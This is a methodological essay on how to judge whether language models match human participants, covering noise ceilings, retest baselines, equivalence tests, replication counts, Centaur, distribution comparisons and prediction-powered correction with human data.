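Every method so far needs several people, or the same person several times, to respond to the same item. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the internal states of language models predicted the brain activity of 32 people learning unfamiliar video games in a scanner. A player's moves decide what appears on the screen next, so people playing the same game soon see different screens. On the first level of one game, 14 of 21 players had a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step. In nearly every game and level, almost all the players had diverged within 10 to 15 steps. Comparing one player's repeated attempts doesn't solve the problem, because the player learns from one attempt to the next.

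The best models' predictions correlated with activity in visual areas at about 0.07 to 0.10. Without a ceiling, it is impossible to tell whether that is most of the predictable activity or very little of it. The study could still compare models, since they all predicted the same noisy recordings. The language models did roughly ten times better than agents that had learned the games by trial and error. Comparing brain regions is harder, since a region may score higher only because the scanner measures it with less noise.

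Botos and colleagues suggest planning future experiments so that researchers can estimate a ceiling on model scores. Players could replay a level several times after they have mastered it, or watch recordings of games. Designers could also build levels with long corridors, where everyone has to make the same moves.

### Comparing people with themselves

The ceilings above suit a model that makes one prediction for everyone, because they treat lasting differences between people as noise. A model that imitates particular individuals needs a different comparison, so researchers ask the same people the same questions again.

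In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants also took the survey, then repeated it two weeks later. The original version of the paper reported that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own when they repeated the survey.

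Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Twin-2K-500* with 2,058 Prolific participants, who answered 500 questions over several weeks. When the participants repeated 88 of the questions, they matched their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The digital twins simulating them scored 88% of that, which implies a raw accuracy of about 72%.

The 85% and 88% are ratios of two accuracies. They are not the share of answers a simulation gets right, or the share of someone's personality it has captured. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how well a predictor with no information about the person would score. A 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper, which uses a newer model, gives the figures needed to calculate that score.

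| Prediction | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy | Share of the gap between the most common answer and the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

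Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the retest scale, although it ignores all differences between people. The interview simulation scores 87%, only halfway between that baseline and people's own consistency. The interviews do add information, since a simulation given only demographics barely beat the baseline.

Toubia and colleagues' measure gives simple rules even higher scores. For questions with a numerical answer, it divides the distance between two answers by the range of the scale and subtracts the result from one. In an example from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a set of 19 studies on the same twins, a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, which scores 0.833. If people's answers were spread evenly over that scale, a predictor that always answered 4 would score 0.71, or 87% of a retest accuracy of 81.7%, without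 distinguishing between any two people. Toubia and colleagues' questions are a mixture of types, so this isn't the right baseline for their 88%, but it shows that a predictor that captures no individual differences can score about that high. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* describes the measure as reflecting how well twins capture such differences, which is true only in comparison with a baseline like this one. *Item-Mean Surrogates* included such a baseline, the crowd's average, and the model did worse than that average.

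Retest accuracy isn't a true ceiling either. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question 80% of the time. Their answers on two occasions match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always answers yes for this person matches 80% of the time, which is 118% of the retest figure. This is the same difference as between a reliability and its square root. People may also remember their earlier answers, which raises the retest figure, or change their minds, which lowers it.

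An average over many questions can also hide large differences between kinds of behavior. Park and colleagues' simulations did best relative to people on attitudes and personality. In economic games with real money, adding interviews and surveys to demographics did not make the simulations more accurate. Their average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games. The simulations were also much more consistent, matching their own earlier answers about 96% of the time, versus about 80% for people. A good score against the retest therefore doesn't show that a simulation varies as people do.

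### Whether to lead with the raw or the corrected score

Supporters of correction can point out that a raw score depends on how much human data the researchers collected. In the earlier example, the model scores 0.60 when the reliability of the human averages is 0.49 and 0.81 when it is 0.90, although neither the model nor the people have changed. Raw scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable, and a reader who sees a correlation of 0.10 with brain recordings may wrongly conclude that the model is useless.

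Raw scores have the advantage of requiring fewer assumptions. Any errors in the reliability estimate carry over to a corrected score, which can also change a great deal with the choice of method, as the smell ratings show. Researchers can also pick the method that gives the more flattering number. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a raw correlation of 0.64 between simulations and people, and 0.74 after correcting for noise in both. Dividing 0.64 by the retest correlation of 0.76 would instead give 84%.

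In *Pixels over Symbols*, a paper from November, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) used raw scores to compare neural networks with people on visual memory tasks, such as judging whether two images seen at different times showed the same object. They recruited 20 people per task on Mechanical Turk and split them into two groups of ten, whose answers correlated at 0.787. They define the corrected score in an appendix but don't use it, because they cared more about agreement between models and people than about how consistent a model is from one training run to the next. Their charts show the models' raw correlations next to the correlation between the two groups of people.

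Bai and colleagues' best models reached 64% of the human figure, a correlation of about 0.50. But the human figure, 0.787, is the correlation between two noisy groups of people. A perfect model would correlate with a group of ten at √0.787, or 0.89, so the best models reached about 57% of that limit. They also excluded anyone who scored below 65% on a task. On the hardest task, only 16% of the workers they recruited reached that score, so they lowered the threshold to 60%. The ceiling therefore applies to people who do these tasks well, and a less selected group would probably be less consistent. They name the small number of participants as a limitation.

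Correcting for human noise doesn't change how models rank on one dataset, because it divides every model's score by the same number. Correcting for the models' own noise can change the order. Suppose one model has a raw correlation of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.95, and another has 0.47 and 0.70. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the model's reliability gives 0.51 and 0.56, which puts the second model ahead. The correction is fair if the claim concerns a way of building models, since differences between training runs are then noise. If the claim concerns one particular model that people will use, the correction would hide a real fault, because the model's inconsistency is part of how it behaves.

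For most human baselines, the raw score is the better main figure to report, provided that the ceiling and the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, appear beside it. The revised paper by Park and colleagues leads with a raw score of 72.8% and a retest accuracy of 79.5% instead of a single ratio. Corrected scores are necessary for comparing results across datasets with different numbers of raters, but they need a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the ceiling. With a sample as small as the three people who rated the odors, that interval may be too wide for the corrected score to be useful.

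## What evidence shows that a model matches people

Researchers who know the noise ceiling still have to decide whether a model is close enough to people to count as a match. They often run an ordinary significance test, find no significant difference, and report that the model performs like people.

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that a model matches people. In the earlier example, a model that scored 88% was not significantly different from nine people who averaged 80%, yet it could have been nearly 20 points better than the average person. Even if people's true average were half a standard deviation below the model's, a study of nine people would miss the difference about three times in four. If a nonsignificant difference counted as evidence of a match, studies with fewer people would find a match more often. Athreya and Malladi's claim of parity for Claude Opus 4.6 has this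 weakness.

### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, researchers have to show that the difference between the model's average and people's average is small. They first fix a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether people's average could be lower than the model's by at least the margin, and one of whether it could be higher by at least the margin. If they reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they conclude that the averages are equivalent within the margin. They can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. A 90% interval is enough because it leaves 5% on each side, and the true difference can't lie beyond both edges at once.

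Suppose the researchers know the model's average precisely, which they can usually arrange by running it many times. With n people, the standard error of the human average is 1/√n standard deviations, so the 90% interval extends 1.645/√n either side. If the true difference is zero, 80% of studies will observe a difference smaller than 1.28/√n. For 80% power, the two distances together have to fit inside the margin Δ:

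(1.645 + 1.28)/√n = Δ, and therefore n ≈ 8.56/Δ².

A study needs about 214 participants to show that people's average is within 0.2 standard deviations of the model's, and about 860 to show that it is within 0.1. On the imaginary test, those margins are 3 points and 1.5 points. With 214 participants, the study establishes equivalence within 3 points only if the observed human average is within about 1.3 points of the model's.

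These numbers are correct only if the model and people are exactly equal on average, which is optimistic. If the true difference is half the margin, the study needs almost three times as many people.

| Margin (standard deviations) | Margin on the imaginary test (points) | People needed if the true difference is zero | People needed if it is half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 34 | 99 |
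| 0.3 | 4.5 | 95 | 275 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 214 | 620 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 860 | 2,470 |

A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. With 10,000 people, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations is five standard errors from zero but well inside an equivalence margin of 0.2 standard deviations. In that case, the model differs from people, but by too little to matter to anyone who accepts that margin.

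Equivalence tests also need enough questions, however many people answer them. If a model's lead over people varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes about 380 questions, (2.93 × 20 / 3)², to show that its average lead on questions of this kind is within 3 points of zero.

### Choosing the margin

Almost any model can pass if the margin is wide enough, so researchers have to justify the margin they choose, ideally by what they plan to do with the model. A pollster who wants to replace respondents in a race that will be decided by two points can't accept a margin of three. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* allowed one group to be up to 10 points worse than another, which is more than half of the standard deviation it assumed. That might be reasonable for a first look at a new kind of explanation, but it would be far too wide for a claim that a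 model has human-level accuracy.

If the claim is that a model reproduces an experimental effect, the margin should be small compared with the effect. The average effect in Holzmeister and colleagues' replications was 0.25, so with a margin of 0.2, a model could pass with an effect anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45. A margin of a quarter of the effect would be more informative, but it requires about 4,400 people in each of two conditions, because the human effect is a difference between two noisy averages. Very few experiments are that large, so few can show that a model gets the size of a typical effect right.

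Researchers can also set the margin for a match using the difference between two human groups they already treat as interchangeable, such as Prolific members and people tested in person. They need large samples to estimate that difference, because two groups of nine people from the same population typically differ by almost half a standard deviation by chance, and a margin that wide would let nearly any model pass.

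However researchers justify the margin, they should fix it before they see the data. Otherwise, someone who sees a 90% interval from −0.05 to 0.28 can choose a margin of 0.3 and claim equivalence. Researchers should also report the interval so that readers can apply a stricter margin.

### Counting reproduced effects

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that use language models in place of participants. The common kinds of evidence it lists include a count of published effects that the model reproduces in the same direction, but not equivalence tests.

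The largest comparison is *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which randomly selected ten articles from each of five psychology and management journals and gave their written scenarios to GPT-4. Each run of the model simulated one participant, with 1.5 times as many runs as the original study had participants. The published version covers 156 experiments and three models. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects (the effects of one factor averaged over the others). But they also produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

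In the first version of the study, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the effects that were significant in people, but it also gave a significant result for 72% of those that were not. A significant result from GPT-4 was therefore poor evidence that people would show the effect. Cui and colleagues point out that some of the original studies may have been too small to detect real effects. But GPT-4's effects were also 1.43 times the original size on average, and only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect.

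A success rate of 81% may be too high. When Holzmeister and colleagues repeated online experiments with new people, only about half of the results replicated. If experiments with written scenarios replicate at a similar rate, a model that imitated people perfectly would also fail to reproduce many of the published effects. A model that reproduces more of them than new participants do may be giving the answers the researchers hoped for. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects covered different experiments and scenario studies may replicate better. A fairer test would repeat the same experiments with new people alongside the model.

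The share of effects a model reproduces also depends on the kind of effect. GPT-4 reproduced 47% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a message persuades younger people but not older ones. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a similar gap, with 76% of 111 main effects reproduced and 27% of interactions, though it tested only 22 of the latter. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui and colleagues' study, the rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

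### Correlating effect sizes

Correlating the sizes of effects in people and in the model uses more of the data than a count does. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 US survey experiments, which had almost 120,000 real participants in total. The simulated and actual effects had a correlation of about 0.85, compared with roughly 0.5 in Cui and colleagues' experiments. *Nature* has since published the study with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

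A model's predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects even if every prediction is twice as large as it should be. For example, three treatments might have true effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 while the model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. These predictions are good enough for choosing the best treatment, but a researcher who used the predicted 0.4 to plan a study of the middle treatment would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

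The correlation also depends on how much the effects vary, because treatments are easier to rank when some work very well and others do nothing. Hewitt and colleagues found lower correlations in a second collection of 15 very large studies, each testing many treatments. Small effects are hard for models to predict in other settings too. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Manning and colleagues in which a model correctly predicted the direction of ten out of twelve effects, and both errors were on smaller effects.

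Hewitt and colleagues asked people to predict the results of the experiments. GPT-4 was about as accurate as their pooled forecasts, and combining the two was more accurate than either alone. Human forecasts, however accurate, are not a replication of the experiments. A model that forecasts well is likewise useful for deciding which treatments to test, but it is not a sample of participants.

### Predicting individual choices

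Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict what individual people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training the open-weight language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. It contains over 10 million decisions by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. For each decision, Centaur takes the instructions and the person's earlier choices as input and assigns a probability to every option.

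A model's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose, averaged over decisions, so lower is better. With two options, giving each a probability of 50% scores 0.69, while giving 80% to the chosen option every time scores 0.22. Centaur predicted people it had not been trained on better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular task. A critical commentary, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, says it did so in 159 of 160 experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the *Nature* version of the Centaur paper, claims that Centaur can predict and simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words.

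Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. If someone has picked the left-hand option nine times out of ten, a model can predict "left" again without knowing what the task is. A simulated participant has to make the whole series of choices, building on its own earlier ones. Binz and colleagues examined some of these simulated series. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compared Centaur with the original Llama models and with task-specific models on both prediction and simulation, and concluded that Centaur does not yet succeed as a synthetic participant.

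Critics have also changed the tasks to see whether Centaur's answers change accordingly. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with one to choose option A, and Centaur still gave answers that suited the original task. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small wording changes that greatly changed the meaning, and found notable gaps between people's answers and those of several models, including Centaur. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* similarly suggests that the model may get much of its accuracy from patterns in the data that have little to do with the task.

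Other tests checked whether Centaur has human limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a news story for *Science*, reports that Centaur recalled too many digits and responded faster than any human could.

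A claim about any experiment that can be described in words has to cover experiments that differ from the training data by a sentence, including unusual ones like these. A defender of Centaur could say that no psychologist would run an experiment that only orders participants to choose option A, but participants would obey the order. The tests don't undo Centaur's accuracy on experiments like those it learned from, but they show that this accuracy doesn't carry over reliably, so a researcher can't assume it will hold for a new experiment.

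Some critics object that even accurate predictions would explain nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could learn almost any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from human minds, and so models behavior but not cognition. This objection is weaker against a claim that a model matches people, because a model could match them without being a theory of the mind. It matters more when researchers go beyond the experiments they have checked. Without a known mechanism, they have little reason to expect the match to continue, so Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human responses for every new use.

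### Comparing whole distributions

A model can match people's average answer without answering as they do. If half of people answer 1 on a seven-point scale and half answer 7, a model that always answers 4 matches their average exactly. Researchers who make claims about how people respond therefore need to compare the full distributions of answers, for example with total variation, the distance measure used in *Forest vs Tree*.

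The distance is hard to interpret alone because two samples of people also differ by chance. Suppose 100 people answer a question whose five options are equally popular in the population. If the researchers split these people at random into two halves of 50, the halves will be about 0.16 apart on average. Fifty answers from a model that follows the human distribution exactly would also be about 0.16 from either half on average. Researchers should therefore report the distance between two halves of the human sample next to the model's distance from one half.

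The table compares these two distances for a model that chooses one option 30% of the time and another 10% of the time. People choose each of these options 20% of the time, so the model's true distance from people is 0.10.

| People in the study | Distance between two halves | Measured distance between one half and the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

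The model's error on a single question is hard to detect with 100 people. With 1,000, the gap between the model and people is more than twice the gap between two groups of people.

The model-to-human comparison also has to use the same sample sizes as the human-to-human one. If the researchers compare 10,000 answers from this flawed model with all 100 people, the measured distance falls to about 0.15 because both samples are larger and less noisy. That is less than the 0.16 between the two halves of the human sample, so the model would look closer to people than people are to one another.

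The yardstick accounts only for chance error, and models have shown errors well beyond that. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' answers varied less than people's. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that synthetic respondents also exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

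In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys of people in the US and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by characteristics such as age, income and education. Their answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, as *Item-Mean Surrogates* had found for individuals. They were also worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Bickley, by contrast, reports that GPT-4's forecasts of experiments were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The groups that a model misrepresents may depend on the task, so a check on one kind of question is weak evidence about another.

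### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand participants

Li Ning, who led Cui and colleagues' team, has a plausible explanation for the inflated effects. People's minds wander, but a model stays essentially the same from one call to the next, so its answers vary less within each group and the effect size is larger. If a model reproduces people's 3-point gap exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15, its effect size is 0.6 instead of 0.2. With 100 responses per group, a test would find the effect 29% of the time in people and 99% of the time in the model. Low variation can also make a trivial gap statistically significant, such as one caused by an irrelevant word in the prompt. Researchers should therefore compare gaps in raw points as well as effect sizes.

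A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and each run samples from them, so a thousand runs of one yes-or-no prompt give a precise estimate of how likely the model is to answer yes. Researchers can sometimes read that probability directly. In principle, it could equal the share of people who would say yes, since models learn from text that many people wrote. But if the model says yes 90% of the time, no number of runs will show whether 60% or 90% of people would say yes.

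The earlier formula for dividing a budget between people and trials also applies here, with prompts in place of people. Suppose rewording a prompt without changing its meaning typically shifts the average answer by 4 points, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. A thousand runs of one wording leave a standard error of 4.0 points, almost all of it from the wording. Fifty runs of each of 20 wordings reduce it to 0.9. Even this more precise estimate describes only the model, because any bias shared by all the wordings remains.

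Some researchers give every run a different persona, such as a 40-year-old nurse in Ohio. This makes the answers more varied, but the variation comes from what the model has learned about nurses and Ohio, and the Pew results suggest that the model exaggerates differences between groups. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) was an early paper on the problem of low variation. It reports GPT-3.5's responses to studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project.

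Simulated participants are better suited to developing theories than to showing that those theories hold for people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) had AI agents design experiments and develop theories from the answers of 25 synthetic participants per experiment, all simulated by Centaur. These participants differed only in how the options were labeled and in random sampling, so they could not show how much people vary. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments they had held back. Only this last step provides evidence about people, and it would have exposed theories that were true only of Centaur.

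### Substitutes or supplements

Hullman and colleagues describe two opposed ways of using model answers in research. In one, researchers check a model against people in some setting and then treat the two as interchangeable in related settings. For example, some use a model to study trust more broadly because it behaves like people in trust games. This approach could let researchers study people who are hard to recruit, or use questionnaires that would exhaust a person.

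Other researchers use model answers only together with human data from the same study, which they use to correct the model's bias. Hullman and colleagues favor this approach for research meant to confirm a hypothesis, but accept uncorrected simulations for exploring ideas.

Their case depends on two conditions that Ludwig and colleagues identified for safely replacing people with a model. One is that the model's training data did not include the study's materials or similar ones, since its accuracy on familiar studies would overstate its accuracy on new ones. Researchers rarely check this. In a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues tested models on new scenarios against human predictions. When Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for details of several of their articles, it couldn't supply them, but a model may have learned a study's finding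 without being able to recall the paper.

The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researchers are studying, which accuracy alone can't guarantee. Suppose conservatives donate $3 more than liberals on average, and a model overestimates conservatives' donations by $2 and underestimates liberals' by $2. If the sample has equal numbers of each, the model's average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference is $7. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly. Using its labels in place of human ones biased the estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

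### Correcting the model with human answers

The correction needs n people who answer the question, the model's predictions for those same people, and its predictions for a much larger number N of other profiles from the same population. In the version known as prediction-powered inference, the estimate of the average answer is

corrected average = Ȳ − λ(m − M),

where Ȳ is the average of the human answers, m is the model's average prediction for the same people, M is its average prediction for the other profiles, and λ is a weight that the researchers choose.

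For example, suppose 200 people give an average rating of 62, and the model predicts an average of 70 for them and 68 for 10,000 others. The model's ratings are far too high, but the error is in both of its averages, so it cancels out in the subtraction. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that these 200 people give slightly higher ratings than the population as a whole would. With λ = 0.5, the corrected average is 62 − 0.5 × 2 = 61.

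The best weight makes the variance of the estimate as small as possible. If N is very large, M has almost no noise, and the variance is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_m + λ²σ_m²)/n,

where σ_Y and σ_m are the standard deviations of the human answers and the model's predictions, and ρ is the correlation between them across people. This is smallest at λ = ρσ_Y/σ_m, which leaves σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. An ordinary human sample would need n/(1 − ρ²) people to do as well.

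| Correlation with individual answers (ρ) | What 200 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 228 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

At ρ = 0.5 the gain is a third, and published gains are smaller. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions, which gave the same precision as at most 11,275 human decisions alone. Another group added model predictions to 100 human responses in two large surveys and gained up to 14%. By the formula, both gains correspond to a ρ of about 0.35.

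The correlation of 0.85 from Hewitt and colleagues can't be used in the formula, because it compares average effects across experiments. The formula needs ρ, the model's correlation with individual people's answers to one question. The reliability of those answers limits ρ. If their reliability is 0.7, ρ can't exceed √0.7, and 200 people can count as at most 200/(1 − 0.7), or about 667 people.

The choice of weight λ also affects precision. A related method starts from the model's average and adds a correction from the human data, which for a simple average amounts to setting λ = 1. The estimate remains unbiased, but if the model's predictions vary as much as people's answers and ρ is 0.35, its variance rises by 30%, so 200 people give only as much precision as 154 would without the model. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*,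 work out when each of several such estimators improves precision, and provide software that helps researchers choose one and split the budget between people and predictions.

The correction also removes only the model's bias relative to the people in the sample, so if they are careless or using chatbots, the corrected average will converge on the wrong value. It needs enough people to measure the model's errors reliably, and Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have recruited that many would be just as happy with the human answers alone. With a gain of 14% on a cheap online panel, they often would be. The same gain would be worth more in a health study where each participant costs hundreds of dollars.

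### What would bring the camps together

The camps could agree on a test of how much a model's answers differ from people's in studies it has never seen. Hullman and colleagues describe Manning and Horton's design for such a test. Researchers define a complete set of scenarios, such as every combination of players, rounds and stakes in a bargaining game, and have people complete a random sample of them. They use part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to measure the model's error. Because the sample is random, they can calculate a confidence interval for the error across the whole set. Collecting the human data after the model's training ended would also rule out memorization.

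Researchers could then express the model's error as a number of people. The average of n people has a typical error of 1/√n standard deviations, so a model with a typical error of e is about as accurate as a sample of 1/e² people. Suppose the model's average differs from the average of 400 people by 0.15 standard deviations in a typical scenario. The human average has its own error of 0.05, so the model's squared error is about 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02. The model is therefore about as accurate as a sample of 50 people, however many times the researchers run it. That might be enough for a pilot study but not for a question that needs 400 people.

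A model whose error is usually small could still fail badly on some scenarios or groups. Researchers could set a margin and count the new studies in which the model's error falls within it, with separate counts for each group they want to compare. If the error falls within the margin in all 29 of 29 randomly chosen studies, they can be 95% confident that it would in at least 90% of such studies. Each of the 29 would need enough people for its own equivalence test, about 214 for a margin of 0.2, or more than 6,000 in all. Recruiting them would be expensive for one laboratory, but the cost would be small compared with the savings if the model then replaced people in hundreds of studies.

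Corrected studies could produce much of this evidence as a by-product, because each one contains human and model answers to the same questions. If researchers always published the model's error and its correlation with individual answers, others could see in which areas the correction had stopped making a difference, and the case for requiring human data in every new study would weaken in those areas. If the errors stayed large or kept changing from topic to topic, as Ratto's results suggest they do now, researchers who treat models as interchangeable with people would have to stop doing so in confirmatory work.

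Such a record cannot show whether a model matches people when human data are impossible to collect, as when simulating what people thought a century ago. These cases especially attract people who favor replacing participants with models, but a model's success with living people on Prolific is weak evidence that it will work in these cases.
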